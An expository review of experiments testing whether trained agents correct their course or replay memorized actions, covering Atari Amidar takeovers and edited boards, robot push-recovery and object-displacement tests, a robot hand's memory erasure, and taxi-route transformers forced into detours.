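Researchers still don't agree on a standard. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the ALE's documentation, warns that an agent can get top scores by memorizing actions and ignoring the screen. The software comes with two versions of each game. The newer one, v5, has a default stickiness of 0.25, while NoFrameskip-v4 has a stickiness of 0. The documentation calls NoFrameskip-v4 the most popular version. So two papers can report scores for the same game even though only one has ruled out simple replay.

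Some researchers turn sticky actions off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) did so in its main evaluation so that random delays would not obscure the results. That evaluation tested how agents cope with changes to a game's appearance or rules. The paper also reports scores with sticky actions. *AtariBench* (2026), which uses 20 games to test models that take in images and text, turns sticky actions off to remove randomness. Memorization is less of a concern if a model has never practiced in the emulator, because it has had no chance to find a winning sequence by trial and error.

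Castro observes that many researchers consider the ALE saturated, with little left to gain in scores, but argues that it is still useful for studying how agents behave. This requires papers to state exactly how they set up the games. *STORI* (2025) adds new kinds of randomness to Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and Bank Heist, and separates randomness that depends on the agent's actions from randomness that does not. Sticky actions would not affect an agent that holds down one button, but random changes in the game itself could.

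## An Amidar agent placed in unfamiliar game states

Sticky actions usually delay an agent's move by only a frame or two. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried larger disturbances. They let a game run for 100 to 900 steps, gave a trained agent control in a situation its own play would not have led to, and recorded how much reward it earned from there.

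Amidar is a game that resembles Pac-Man. The player moves around a grid of 88 line segments and scores by crossing a segment for the first time, which fills it in. Five enemies move along the same grid, and the episode ends when one touches the player. The game is deterministic, and the enemies follow fixed tracks on a fixed schedule.

The main agent was an improved version of DQN, trained for about 50 million actions. It received the current screen and the three before it, and chose among five movement actions. Any increase in the score counted as a reward of 1, regardless of its size.

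### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues sort the states of a game by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent reaches, with a probability above some tiny threshold, by following its own policy from the start. Off-policy states are those it doesn't reach that way but some other policy would. Unreachable states are valid under the game's rules, but no policy leads to them from the start.

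On the line, the agent starts at 0 and moves at most one unit per step, and we can define the state as its position and the number of steps so far. Being at 5 after step 5 is on-policy. Pushing the agent back to 2 at that point creates an off-policy state, which an agent could have reached by pausing three times. Pushing it forward to 8 creates an unreachable state, because no agent can move eight units in five steps.

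To do well in an off-policy or unreachable state s, an agent has to satisfy two conditions for every action a:

|q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ

q*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β

Here q_π(s, a) is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, q̂(s, a) is the network's estimate of that reward, and q*(s, a) is the highest expected future reward under any policy. The thresholds δ and β are small, so the agent has to predict its own reward accurately and earn nearly as much as possible. Witty and colleagues call meeting both requirements interpolation in off-policy states and extrapolation in unreachable ones. They call good performance in on-policy states repetition, and consider it the weakest of the three.

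An off-policy state may still be familiar to the agent, because agents take random actions during training and can visit many states that their final policy avoids. With enough exploration, a table with a separate entry for every reachable state could pass the test for interpolation without generalizing. Witty and colleagues therefore prefer unreachable states as a test of generalization. Off-policy states are at least as interesting for studying recovery, since an agent's own mistakes can lead to them.

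### Taking over in the middle of a game

Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states in three ways. In the first, the agent played normally for a set number of steps, then took 10 or 20 random actions before its policy resumed control. The enemies stay on schedule during those actions, so the player ends up out of position and behind its usual timing.

In the second, called an agent swap, the agent took over from another trained agent. The five agents that supplied these states differed in the size of their networks or in how much they had explored, and no agent received states from its own games. In the third, it took over from a person. Four people played 30 games each, and the researchers randomly chose 75 sequences of play that lasted more than 1,000 steps. They took a state from each sequence after 100, 200 and so on up to 900 steps, for a total of 675. The person had survived at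 least another 100 steps from each state, so it was possible to survive that long from all of them.

After all of these takeovers, the network overestimated how much reward the agent would go on to earn. In normal games its errors were small, and it underestimated about as often as it overestimated. The agent still did better after takeovers than on boards that the researchers had edited before play, where its episodes were consistently shorter and the network's overestimates were larger.

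The rewards after a takeover are harder to interpret, because Witty and colleagues expressed them as a share of the reward in a full normal game. Each segment gives a reward only once, so less is left to earn later in the game. Suppose an agent normally earns 50, with 30 of that in the first 500 steps. If it takes over after step 500 and plays as well as usual, it earns 20, or 40% of its normal reward. A fairer comparison would be with what the agent earns after step 500 of an undisturbed game, but this would still be inexact after an agent swap or a human takeover, because the previous player may have filled more or fewer segments than the agent would have.

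Witty and colleagues knew that an agent's reward depends on how much is available from the state it is placed in. To account for this on the edited boards, they trained separate benchmark agents on each kind of edit, but they did not train any on the takeover states. They also didn't compare the agent with a replay of its usual actions. We therefore can't tell from a low reward after a takeover how much of the loss came from bad play.

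### Boards edited before play

The worst failures came from edits made before the first step, which changed the starting conditions rather than disturbing the agent mid-episode. The researchers made these edits in Intervenidar, their own version of the game. The table gives the reward of the benchmark agent trained on each edit, as a share of the baseline reward.

| Edit | Benchmark agent's reward |
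|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| Player starts at a random position | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy shifted 1–20 steps along its track | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The last figure is odd, because a board with fewer enemies should be no harder. That benchmark agent probably learned badly, which makes it a poor guide to how much reward was available. The other benchmark agents show that an agent could still earn most of the usual reward.

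The standard agent did worst when segments were already filled or when the player started in a random position. It mostly stood still and often died without crossing a single segment. In one example, filling one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though the board was slightly closer to complete.

The agent stood still because the altered screen changed its actions, so it was using feedback rather than replaying a memorized sequence. A replay would have done much better, because filling a segment shouldn't change where the player can go, and the enemies would have kept to their schedule. An agent that repeated its usual moves would have taken its usual route safely and lost only the reward for the segments that were already filled. Feedback made this agent do worse, most likely because it had learned one good route as a chain of reactions to particular screens, and those reactions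 were no use on other screens.

Results from random starting positions are harder to interpret because moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy and puts it in a place it normally reaches at a different time. Any of these changes could cause the agent to fail. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, give teleporting the player as an example of a "fat-hand" intervention, one that unintentionally changes other relevant things. Filling a segment changes much less, so the agent's failure there is more informative.

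### What the overestimates show

Witty and colleagues measured the network's error as v̂(s) − v_π(s), where v̂(s) is the reward it predicts from state s and v_π(s) is the reward the agent actually earns from there, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Raw reward can make an agent look bad when there is nothing left to earn, but an accurate network predicts 0 in that case, so its error is 0.

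A network that predicts a good score while its agent stands still until it dies could be right about how much reward the board offers, even though the agent does not seem to register its situation. If a good player could earn 10, the network predicts 10 and the agent earns 1, the error is 9, but the network is wrong only about what the agent will do. The benchmark agents show that plenty of reward was available on boards with filled segments.

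v̂(s) can also be too high without any systematic optimism, because it is the highest of the network's estimates for the five actions. Suppose every action is really worth 2 and the network's estimates are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The estimates are right on average, but v̂(s) is 4. Larger random errors in unfamiliar states would therefore push v̂ up.

The researchers also compared the activity of the network's last layer on the edited boards with its activity on training states. The activity was furthest from anything in training on the boards where the agent did worst, those with filled segments and random starting positions. They conclude that the agent did not recognize these states. This fits the poor play, but it also means that the network responded differently to the edited boards than to ordinary ones. The edits changed its activity a lot but did not lead it to choose a suitable action or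 lower its prediction.

The researchers also found that reward was lower where the network overestimated it more, and took this to mean that choosing good actions and predicting reward are related abilities. But much of this pattern follows from calculating the error as predicted reward minus earned reward. Even a network that predicted 10 in every state would produce it. If the agent earned 9 in one state and 1 in another, the errors would be 1 and 9. The researchers then divided each error by the earned reward, which turns 1 and 9 into about 0.1 and 9.

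### Training that helped

The most effective change was to start every training episode with 50 random actions. The resulting agent earned more than the standard one in every condition, and nearly twice as much after human takeovers and on the edited boards. When an enemy was out of position, this agent earned almost as much as the one trained for that edit.

The random actions came only at the start of training episodes, yet they helped with takeovers hundreds of steps into a game. This may be because the enemies move on a fixed schedule. An agent that acts randomly for 50 steps is out of its usual timing with them for the rest of the episode, so it has to learn to play from many combinations of player and enemy positions.

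With longer training, the agent earned more in the normal game but did slightly worse in unfamiliar states. The researchers compared copies of the agent saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions. Some smaller networks also did better in unfamiliar states, especially one with half as many units in its fully connected layers, which turn the features found in the image into value estimates.

In the journal version of the study, which has the same title, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2021) stated that their analysis focused on deep Q-networks. This limit is sensible because the original experiments tested variants of one type of agent on one game.

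### Toybox and the enemies' schedule

Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rebuilt Amidar, Breakout and Space Invaders in *Toybox* so that researchers can pause a game at any point, edit its state and resume it. They also tested Amidar agents, which had trained with enemies that moved on a fixed schedule, against enemies that followed a simple rule for bouncing around the board, turned at random, or chased the player when it was in view.

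One agent seemed to cope surprisingly well when the enemies started close by, but it was using up its jumps at the start of the game. A jump lets the player pass an enemy. Without jumps, the agent died quickly under every rule for enemy movement except the fixed schedule. That exception means little, because scheduled enemies return to their usual track on the next step, wherever the experimenter puts them.

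Tosch and colleagues concluded that the agents may have memorized the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies. The agents' failure against enemies that turn at random is better evidence for this than their failure against enemies that chase the player, because chasing enemies would make the game harder for anyone. An agent that had learned to keep away from nearby enemies should have been able to avoid ones that turn at random.

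The Breakout agent, which moves a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks, was more flexible. The researchers launched the ball at 72 different angles, and the agent coped with most of them, though its scores varied a lot. No player could score when the ball moved horizontally, because it never reached a brick or the paddle. When the ball moved vertically, the agent sometimes hit it with the exact center of the paddle every time, so the ball went up and down the same line and the score stopped rising. In those games, the agent corrected its position well enough to keep the ball in play indefinitely but didn't clear the board.

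### Newer agents and other tasks

Training with sticky actions does not stop agents from doing worse when a game is edited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested several kinds of agent trained this way on 32 variations of 17 Atari games. Every kind of agent scored significantly lower on the variations than on the original games, even though the variations were meant to be simpler.

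A drone-racing policy failed similarly in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026). Researchers trained it on a figure-eight track, then added a gate on the path it already flew. The drone cleared the new gate, then lost stability and crashed. The paper describes policies trained on one track as having effectively memorized a single trajectory. But a policy that ignored the new gate would have flown on as usual, as with the filled segment in Amidar.

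*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the problem of shrinking rewards by giving the agent a single task, such as picking up a key. The researchers ran a policy 100 times in a simulated building to find which rooms it could reach, then started the agent they were testing from 10 random positions in each of those rooms. They scored the agent by whether it completed the task, so starting late did not lower its score. But the agent chose every action from its new starting position onward, so this tests varied starts.

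The closest successor to the agent swap is relay evaluation, in which one agent takes over a simulated robot while another is running it. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents on four robots. They took starting states only from each agent's most successful runs, and counted a failure if the robot fell or the simulator otherwise ended the run. For comparison, they measured how often the original agent failed when it continued from the same states, which the Amidar takeover experiment did not do. The table shows failure rates for two common training algorithms, PPO and SAC, when an agent took over from others trained with the same algorithm.

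| Robot | PPO: original agent | PPO: new agent | SAC: original agent | SAC: new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Two-legged walker | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| One-legged hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Four-legged ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Most of these failures can't be due to states that are impossible to recover from, since the original agents almost never failed from the same states. The ant's low failure rate is weaker evidence of skill, because a four-legged robot is hard to knock over whatever the agent does.

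Unlike the Amidar network's optimistic value estimates, the SAC agents' estimates fell in unfamiliar states. On the humanoid, they averaged about 590 in an agent's own states. In states from other SAC agents, they averaged 305 when the new agent went on to succeed and 103 when it failed. An agent can therefore fail after a takeover even when its network gives the state a lower value.

As in Amidar, more varied starting states helped. Lan and colleagues restarted SAC agents from states they had visited earlier in training, which cut failures after takeovers by more than two-thirds in most settings. They suggest that the ordinary agents had memorized a small set of actions for a limited number of states. But they also observed that each agent balanced by holding the robot's upper body in its own posture. After a takeover, an agent had to move the robot from the other agent's posture to its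 own without falling. Even an agent that used feedback at every step could have failed to learn this.

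## Pushed simulated robots and displaced objects

Lan and colleagues counted a takeover as a failure if the robot fell, so a robot that stayed on its feet but walked off in the wrong direction would have passed. Many tests in which researchers push a walking robot also show only whether it keeps its balance, which it can do without getting where it was going. Tests that move an object the robot is handling are easier to interpret, because the robot can't put a lid on a box just by keeping its arm steady.

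### Pushing walkers and turning swimmers

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained simple policies to move standard simulated robots. In the simplest policies, each motor command was a weighted sum of the robot's joint angles, speeds and other measurements, plus a constant. A richer version first passed the measurements through a set of sine functions with random settings. On most tasks, these policies earned about as much reward as the neural networks in earlier work, or more.

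In the usual version of these tasks, every episode starts with the robot in nearly the same posture, and a walking robot's episode ends when it falls. The two-legged walker learned to walk well from that start, but even a small push made it fall, and it couldn't get up. A simulated swimmer couldn't turn back after the experimenters changed its heading. Both policies worked only in the narrow range of states that the robots usually visited in training. Since a fall ended the episode, the walker never had a chance to learn what to do on the ground. These failures are not evidence that the robots were replaying a fixed sequence of actions, because both used feedback at every step.

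The researchers then changed the tasks. The walker began some episodes lying on the ground, the swimmer began facing in random directions, and no episode ended early. They also changed the reward. For the walker and the one-legged hopper, the reward at each step became

v − 3(h − h*)² − 0.1‖a‖²

where v is forward speed, h is the height of the torso, h* is the height it should have, and a is the list of motor commands. A robot whose torso is half a meter too low loses 0.75 per step, so getting up pays off even before it moves forward.

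Rajeswaran and colleagues pushed a trained walker and hopper for half a second along their direction of travel, turned a trained swimmer by up to 90° either way, and measured how far each robot traveled. Some robots had trained with episodes that ended when the robot fell, some with longer episodes but a narrow range of starting states, and some with varied starting states. Those trained from varied starting states traveled farthest.

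The researchers had not pushed any of these robots during training, but recovery wasn't entirely new to the robots. Some of the walker's training episodes began in states much like the one a push leaves it in when it falls, so it had probably already learned the necessary corrections. Passive stability can't explain these recoveries, because a fallen walker does not stand up without active control.

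The walker and the hopper have no destination and can't turn, because they move in a vertical plane. Once they are up and moving forward, they are back on course. The swimmer's test is closer to a test of recovery toward a target, because the swimmer could swim well in the wrong direction and had to turn back to the heading that the reward favored. Training had covered this too, with random starting headings.

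### Walking without feedback

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tried to make similar robots move without any information about their state. They gave each joint an oscillator that produces a desired angle at time t:

q_i(t) = a_i sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i

Here a_i sets how far joint i swings, b_i sets the middle of the swing, and φ_i sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ_i advances at one speed while the leg swings and at another while it supports the body. Each robot had only about a dozen of these settings, and a search algorithm tried different values for them and favored those that scored well. A computer could calculate the whole sequence of desired angles before the robot took its first step.

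The oscillators moved all five simulated robots. They outscored SAC, the strongest of the learning algorithms in the comparison, on the swimmer (356 to 240) but scored less than half as much on the other four. Their success with the walker and the hopper surprised the researchers, because one might expect both robots to need feedback to balance.

In the disturbance test, Raffin and colleagues pushed the robots with a force of 5 newtons in random directions, about 50 times per episode. The pushes lowered the oscillators' scores, and the researchers note that a robot controlled by oscillators cannot recover if it falls.

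Sensor faults had no effect on the oscillators, which don't use sensors. But SAC's performance fell rapidly when the researchers added noise to one sensor or held its reading constant. A SAC agent trained with noise on that sensor coped much better, which suggests that the ordinary agent had come to depend on a reading it didn't need to do the task well. So if an agent does worse after an experimenter blocks a sensor, this doesn't prove that the sensor was guiding useful corrections.

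The oscillator robots did have some feedback at the joints. A separate controller at each joint compared the actual angle q with the desired one and applied a torque of

k_p(q_desired − q) − k_d q̇

where q̇ is the joint's speed. For the hopper, k_p was 10 and k_d was 0.5. If a push left a joint at rest 0.1 radians (about 6°) from its desired angle, the controller would apply a torque of 1 to bring it back. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the environment, because real robots usually come with one. On that view, its corrections are a form of passive stability, since they would also happen if the robot were replaying recorded commands.

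A test on a real four-legged robot with springs in its joints is more convincing evidence for passive stability than the simulations, because a fixed sequence can work in a deterministic simulator even if a tiny deviation would ruin it. The oscillators moved the real robot at 0.36 meters per second, compared with 0.55 in simulation. SAC reached 0.81 in simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot, where its commands were too jerky. The real robot differed from the simulated one in many ways that the oscillators could not sense, so its body and joint controllers must have compensated for the differences.

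A legged robot may therefore keep walking after a light push because of its springs, feet and joint controllers, but these can't restore its direction. If a push turned the four-legged robot to one side, the oscillators would carry on as before and it would walk off in the new direction. Returning to the original heading is thus better evidence that the policy made a correction than staying upright is.

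### Staying up and staying on course

In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to follow reference motions such as walking and dancing. Two seconds into each ten-second simulated run, they pushed the robot's pelvis for 0.2 seconds with a force of 50 to 200 newtons, while the reference motion continued. The robot counted as recovered if, within five seconds of the push, it came within 30° of the reference heading and 0.5 meters per second of the reference velocity, and stayed within both limits until the run ended.

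The new policy passed 61.4% of trials on motions it had not trained on, compared with 16.6% and 0.5% for two rival controllers. But the controller with the lowest score was hardly following the motions even before the push. In a supplementary test with a more balanced mix of motions, it was outside the tolerances at some point in the second before the push in 99% of trials, compared with 20% for the new policy. Trials in which the push never took the robot outside the tolerances also counted as recoveries. Scoring the same runs without a push would show how much the push affected each result.

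The policy receives the reference heading and velocity as inputs, with the heading expressed as the difference from the robot's current one. It therefore observes its error directly, as if the agent on the line could observe 10 − x. A version trained without the heading input recovered in 39.5% of trials, and one without the velocity input in 42.9%, which suggests the policy uses these inputs to get back on course. However, the version without the heading input also had about twice the average heading error in the main tracking test, which had no pushes, so its lower recovery rate partly reflects generally worse tracking.

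This score doesn't require the robot to be standing. If the reference motion were nearly stationary, a fallen robot facing the right way could pass. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, used nearly the opposite criterion. They suddenly changed the velocity of a simulated G1 by 3 meters per second in one of four directions, and counted it as a success if the robot didn't fall.

Their policy was rewarded for keeping its momentum, foot forces and foot contacts similar to those in computer-generated walking and running. It stayed up in 91.4% of trials, compared with 73.4% for a policy rewarded for imitating body movements and 5.5% for one with nothing to imitate. All three had trained with the same program of pushes. The last policy's near-total failure suggests that the robot's body can do little by itself to absorb such a push.

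Lee and colleagues also measured how long the robot took to return to its commanded velocity and an upright posture. The average was 2.5 seconds for their policy and 4.8 seconds for the policy that imitated body movements. These averages include a fixed penalty for each fall, so a policy that falls less often gets a lower average even if it recovers no faster when it stays up.

In a third test, *RecoverFormer* (Liu, 2026) required the same robot to return to stable standing. The table compares the three tests by impulse (force multiplied by duration) because the effect of a push depends on both. An impulse of 30 newton-seconds changes the speed of a robot of this weight by about 0.9 meters per second.

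| Study | Impulse (newton-seconds) | What counts as recovery | Success rate | Pushes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10–40 | Back near the reference heading and velocity | 61% | None described |
| Lee and colleagues | 99 | No fall | 91% | Yes |
| Liu | 5–30 | Back to stable standing | 100% at 5, 68% at 30 | Yes, but shorter |

In *RecoverFormer*, the policy trained on pushes of 50 to 200 newtons that lasted one control step (a fiftieth of a second). The test pushes lasted a tenth of a second and reached 300 newtons. Even the weakest test push therefore had a larger impulse than the strongest training push (5 newton-seconds against 4).

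The same robot recovered every time when walls were nearby, even from pushes of 300 newtons. Liu says the policy made use of the walls, but they may also have helped passively. The robot is 1.27 meters tall, and a tilt of 45° counts as a fall. Tipping over stiffly to that angle would move its head about 1.27 × sin 45° ≈ 0.9 meters sideways, so a wall closer than that could stop the fall whatever the policy did. This can't be the whole explanation, because the robot also recovered every time from pushes of 150 newtons with a wall 1.4 meters away.

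A replay control, run with and without the walls, would show how much the walls helped passively. None of the three studies reports one.

### Erasing a robot hand's memory

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) disturbed a policy's memory without changing the physical situation. They trained the policy in simulation to handle a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software works out the moves that solve the puzzle, and the policy carries them out one at a time, either flipping the cube to bring a different face to the top or turning the top face by 90°. The policy chooses an action 12.5 times per second, and its memory carries information from one step to the next.

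In training, the cube's size and weight, the strength of gravity and other properties varied between episodes. The policy didn't receive these values, so it could learn about them only by handling the cube.

For the main test, a simulated hand had to flip the cube 50 times. After the 10th flip and again after the 30th, the researchers erased the policy's memory. They ran 10,000 trials and calculated the policy's average time and failure rate for each flip. The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, the later averages would have left out the trials with the most difficult physics, and the policy would have seemed to speed up even if it hadn't.

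Without any disturbance, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds. Erasing the memory slowed the next flip, but the delay was much smaller than on the first flip, and the times then came down again. The failure rate stayed close to zero. Akkaya and colleagues attribute the smaller delay to the cube's placement in the hand, which was random at the start of each trial but already good when they erased the memory.

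They think the policy slowed down because it had to relearn the cube's physical properties. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The predictions were near chance at the start of a run and more than 80% correct after the hand had manipulated the cube for a few seconds. So the memory contained information about the cube's physical properties, and erasing the memory would remove it.

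The hand went on to the next flip. A policy that counted through a long list of stored movements would have lost its place, as the replay agent on the line did when the experimenter reset its step count. Each flip has a definite end position for the cube, so the hand was reaching targets as well as keeping hold of the cube.

However, the erasure always came just after a completed flip. Suppose a policy looked at the cube only at the start of each flip, then carried out the flip's roughly 50 actions over four seconds without looking again. It would have no plan to lose between flips. Such a policy would probably drop a cube of unpredictable size and weight, but erasing the memory between flips doesn't rule that policy out. Erasing the memory halfway through a flip would be a better test. Training had also partly prepared the tested policy for this disturbance, because it started every episode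 with an empty memory.

For comparison, the researchers left the memory intact and changed the simulated physics after the same flips. The policy slowed down again, but failed more often than after a memory erasure. The researchers suggest that it was still acting as if the old physics applied. Selection may also have contributed, because runs that reached the 10th flip were more likely to have had easy physics, which the change replaced with a new random draw.

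On the real hand, the researchers poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe, tied fingers together, and covered the hand with a blanket. The policy had not been trained on any of these disturbances, but it still completed several moves under each one. When the hand turned the wrong face of the cube by mistake, the best policies usually turned it back and then made the intended turn. This is closer to recovery than anything in the memory test, because the hand had to undo a change before it could reach its target. But the researchers did not count how often the hand succeeded in these situations.

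### Moving the lid and the peg

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) moved the object a robot was handling. They trained simulated robot arms on several tasks, including putting a lid on a box and a peg into a hole. The agents received only an observation of the finished state, such as the lid in place, and no reward.

In contrastive reinforcement learning, an agent learns from its own attempts to score how likely an action a in state s is to lead to a later state g. Neural networks convert the state and action into one list of numbers, φ(s, a), and the later state into another, ψ(g). The score, φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g), is found by multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Training raises the score for states that came later in the same attempt and lowers it for states from other attempts. The policy learns to choose actions that score highly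 for the goal it is given.

These agents always attempted the final goal while collecting experience. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with the same method but had them attempt a range of human-chosen goals, from easy to hard.

After training, the researchers shifted the lid or the peg by a random distance of up to 5 cm along each of three axes, or at most about 8.7 cm in total. The shift came either at the start of the episode or partway through, at step 20 for the lid and step 50 for the peg. The agents trained on a single goal coped well with shifts at the start, and Liu and colleagues call them "somewhat robust" to shifts during the episode. These agents did better than those trained on many goals in three of the four combinations of task and timing.

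The single-goal agents also succeeded considerably more often without any disturbance, so this comparison doesn't show that they were better at recovering. Suppose one agent's success rate falls from 90% to 60% when the object moves, and another's falls from 50% to 45%. The first agent still succeeds more often, but its rate drops by 30 percentage points and the second's by only 5. To compare recovery, we need to know how much the disturbance lowered each agent's success rate.

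The shifts during the episode are more useful for detecting a fixed plan, but their difficulty depends on what the arm is doing when they happen. If the gripper hasn't reached the lid by step 20, the agent only has to reach for a slightly different place. If the gripper is already holding the lid, the shift may pull the lid loose, and the agent then has to pick it up again.

A lid doesn't move onto its box by itself, so passive stability probably doesn't explain the successes. But some shifts may have been so small that an arm repeating its usual movements would still have grasped the object and succeeded. A replay control would show how often this was the case.

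The researchers did not shift objects in this way during training, but the agents had pushed objects around, dropped them and flipped them over while learning. Those that handled the peg had learned to bend down and pick it up again after dropping it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the single-goal agents were more robust because they had explored more widely. If so, a lid a few centimeters out of place may have been as familiar to them as lying on the ground was to the walkers.

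In a separate experiment, the researchers put an agent in a maze with a goal it could not reach. The agent seemed to head toward the goal and then got stuck. Like the salmon whose home stream has dried up, it would fail any test that scored it on reaching the goal, even though its movements appeared to be directed there.

The goal for the lid and the peg was always in the same place, so these shifts can't show whether an agent was aiming for the box or for a fixed point in space. The experimenter would have to move the box to test that.

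## Taxi-route models forced to take detours

A model that writes driving directions has no sensors, so it can locate the taxi only by keeping track of the turns so far. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such models on rides through Manhattan, then overrode some of their turns. Two of the three models almost never arrived after a detour. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same models and found that even these two had an internal signal that could steer them in a chosen direction.

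### Directions without a view of the street

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each running from one intersection to the next. Each street leaves its intersection in one of eight compass directions, and no two streets leave an intersection in the same direction. Each ride is a sequence of tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. The sequence consists of the origin, the destination, the moves (such as N or SW) and an end marker.

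The models are transformers, the kind of neural network used in chatbots, trained to predict the next token. In the test, a model receives an origin and a destination that never appeared together in its training data. At each step, it appends the move it gives the highest probability, and it stops when it produces the end marker.

The origin and the moves determine where the taxi is, so a model with an accurate map could always work out its position. On the line, an agent that used only its own past actions never detected a push. The taxi models can do better because the experimenters write each forced move into the sequence. If they had moved the taxi without changing the sequence, no model could have corrected for it.

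Vafa and colleagues made three sets of training rides. For the first, they calculated the shortest path between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides. For the second, they added random delays to the streets, as traffic would, and recalculated the shortest path, using 50 different sets of delays. The third set consisted of random walks, in which the taxi takes up to 100 random legal moves and the destination is wherever it ends up.

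Without detours, between 96% and 99% of the three models' rides were valid, meaning that every move followed a real street and the ride ended at the destination. The shortest-path model found the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

### Overriding the model's moves

In the detour test, the experimenters had a fixed probability of replacing each of the model's moves with a detour. A random detour was a legal move chosen at random, and an adversarial detour was the legal move that the model rated least likely. Every detour left a valid route to the destination within the 100-move limit. The table shows the percentage of valid rides.

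| Training rides | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

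The shortest-path model probably failed after nearly every detour, even though it scored 69% with 1% detours. Its training rides average about 38 moves. If test rides are about as long, the chance that none of a ride's moves is replaced is 0.99³⁸, or about 68%, so almost all of the model's valid rides were probably rides without a detour. Failing after nearly any detour would also explain why adversarial detours did it little more harm than random ones.

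A model that planned its whole route at the start, from the origin and destination, and never corrected its course would have scored about the same as this one did. It would have completed the rides without detours, but in nearly all the others it would have ended at the wrong intersection or tried to drive down a street that doesn't exist. The scores alone therefore don't rule out that the model works this way.

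The random-walk model can't be following a fixed list of directions, because it completed 93% of rides even when the experimenters could override half of its moves with the ones it assigned the lowest probability.

### What random walks add to training

The random-walk model was also much larger than the shortest-path model, with 1.5 billion parameters against 89 million, and it trained on far more data. But these differences can't be the main reason for its success, because the noisy-shortest-path model was just as large and failed almost as badly as the shortest-path model. The noisy-shortest-path model also processed more text than the random-walk model, about 8.4 billion tokens in five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion in a single pass.

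The content of the rides is a better explanation. A shortest path never includes a wrong turn followed by a correction, so these models had no examples of what to do after a detour, much like policies cloned from narrow demonstrations. Random walks include many turns away from the destination, and random detours hardly disturbed the random-walk model because every move in its training rides was random. Adversarial detours are a harder test because they repeatedly force unlikely moves, producing routes that are rare even among random walks.

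Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in models trained to continue games of Othello, a board game. When they replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, a model trained on championship games finished 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for a model trained on synthetic games. The model has no target to reach in this test, so the test measures only whether it can still follow the rules after its moves are replaced.

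### The case for an incoherent map

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned a coherent map of Manhattan and that this made them fragile. Besides the detours, their evidence included a test in which they gave a model two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after either route, so a model with an accurate map should accept the same ones after both. The shortest-path model passed for 10% of the intersection-destination pairs and the random-walk model for 50%.

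The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions. A program traced 6,400 of the model's rides and added a new street whenever a move didn't match a real street. The map had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they took correct rides and changed moves at random, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those rides looked much more like real Manhattan.

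These tests all use the model's output. A strange map could come from a model that stores the wrong streets, or from one that stores the right streets but sometimes tracks its position incorrectly.

### Inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by examining the activity inside the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a list of numbers, u, the intersection's signature. They then took rides not used to calculate the signatures and guessed the taxi's position by finding the signature closest to the current activity. For 99.6% of intersections, the guess was right at least 90% of the time.

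Activity that encodes position might still have no effect on the model's moves, so the researchers also changed it. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, just west of its destination, and should go east. From another intersection T, just north of the destination, it should go south. The researchers altered the activity h about a quarter of the way through the model's calculation:

h → h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

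The taxi was still at X, but in 93% of 200 cases the model chose the move that would have been right from T. It did so in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit. This is strong evidence that the model uses its internal position to choose moves.

The model also represents how the streets connect. The researchers used its activity to predict which intersection a given legal move would lead to, and they were right 89% of the time, even for starting intersections they had left out when fitting the prediction.

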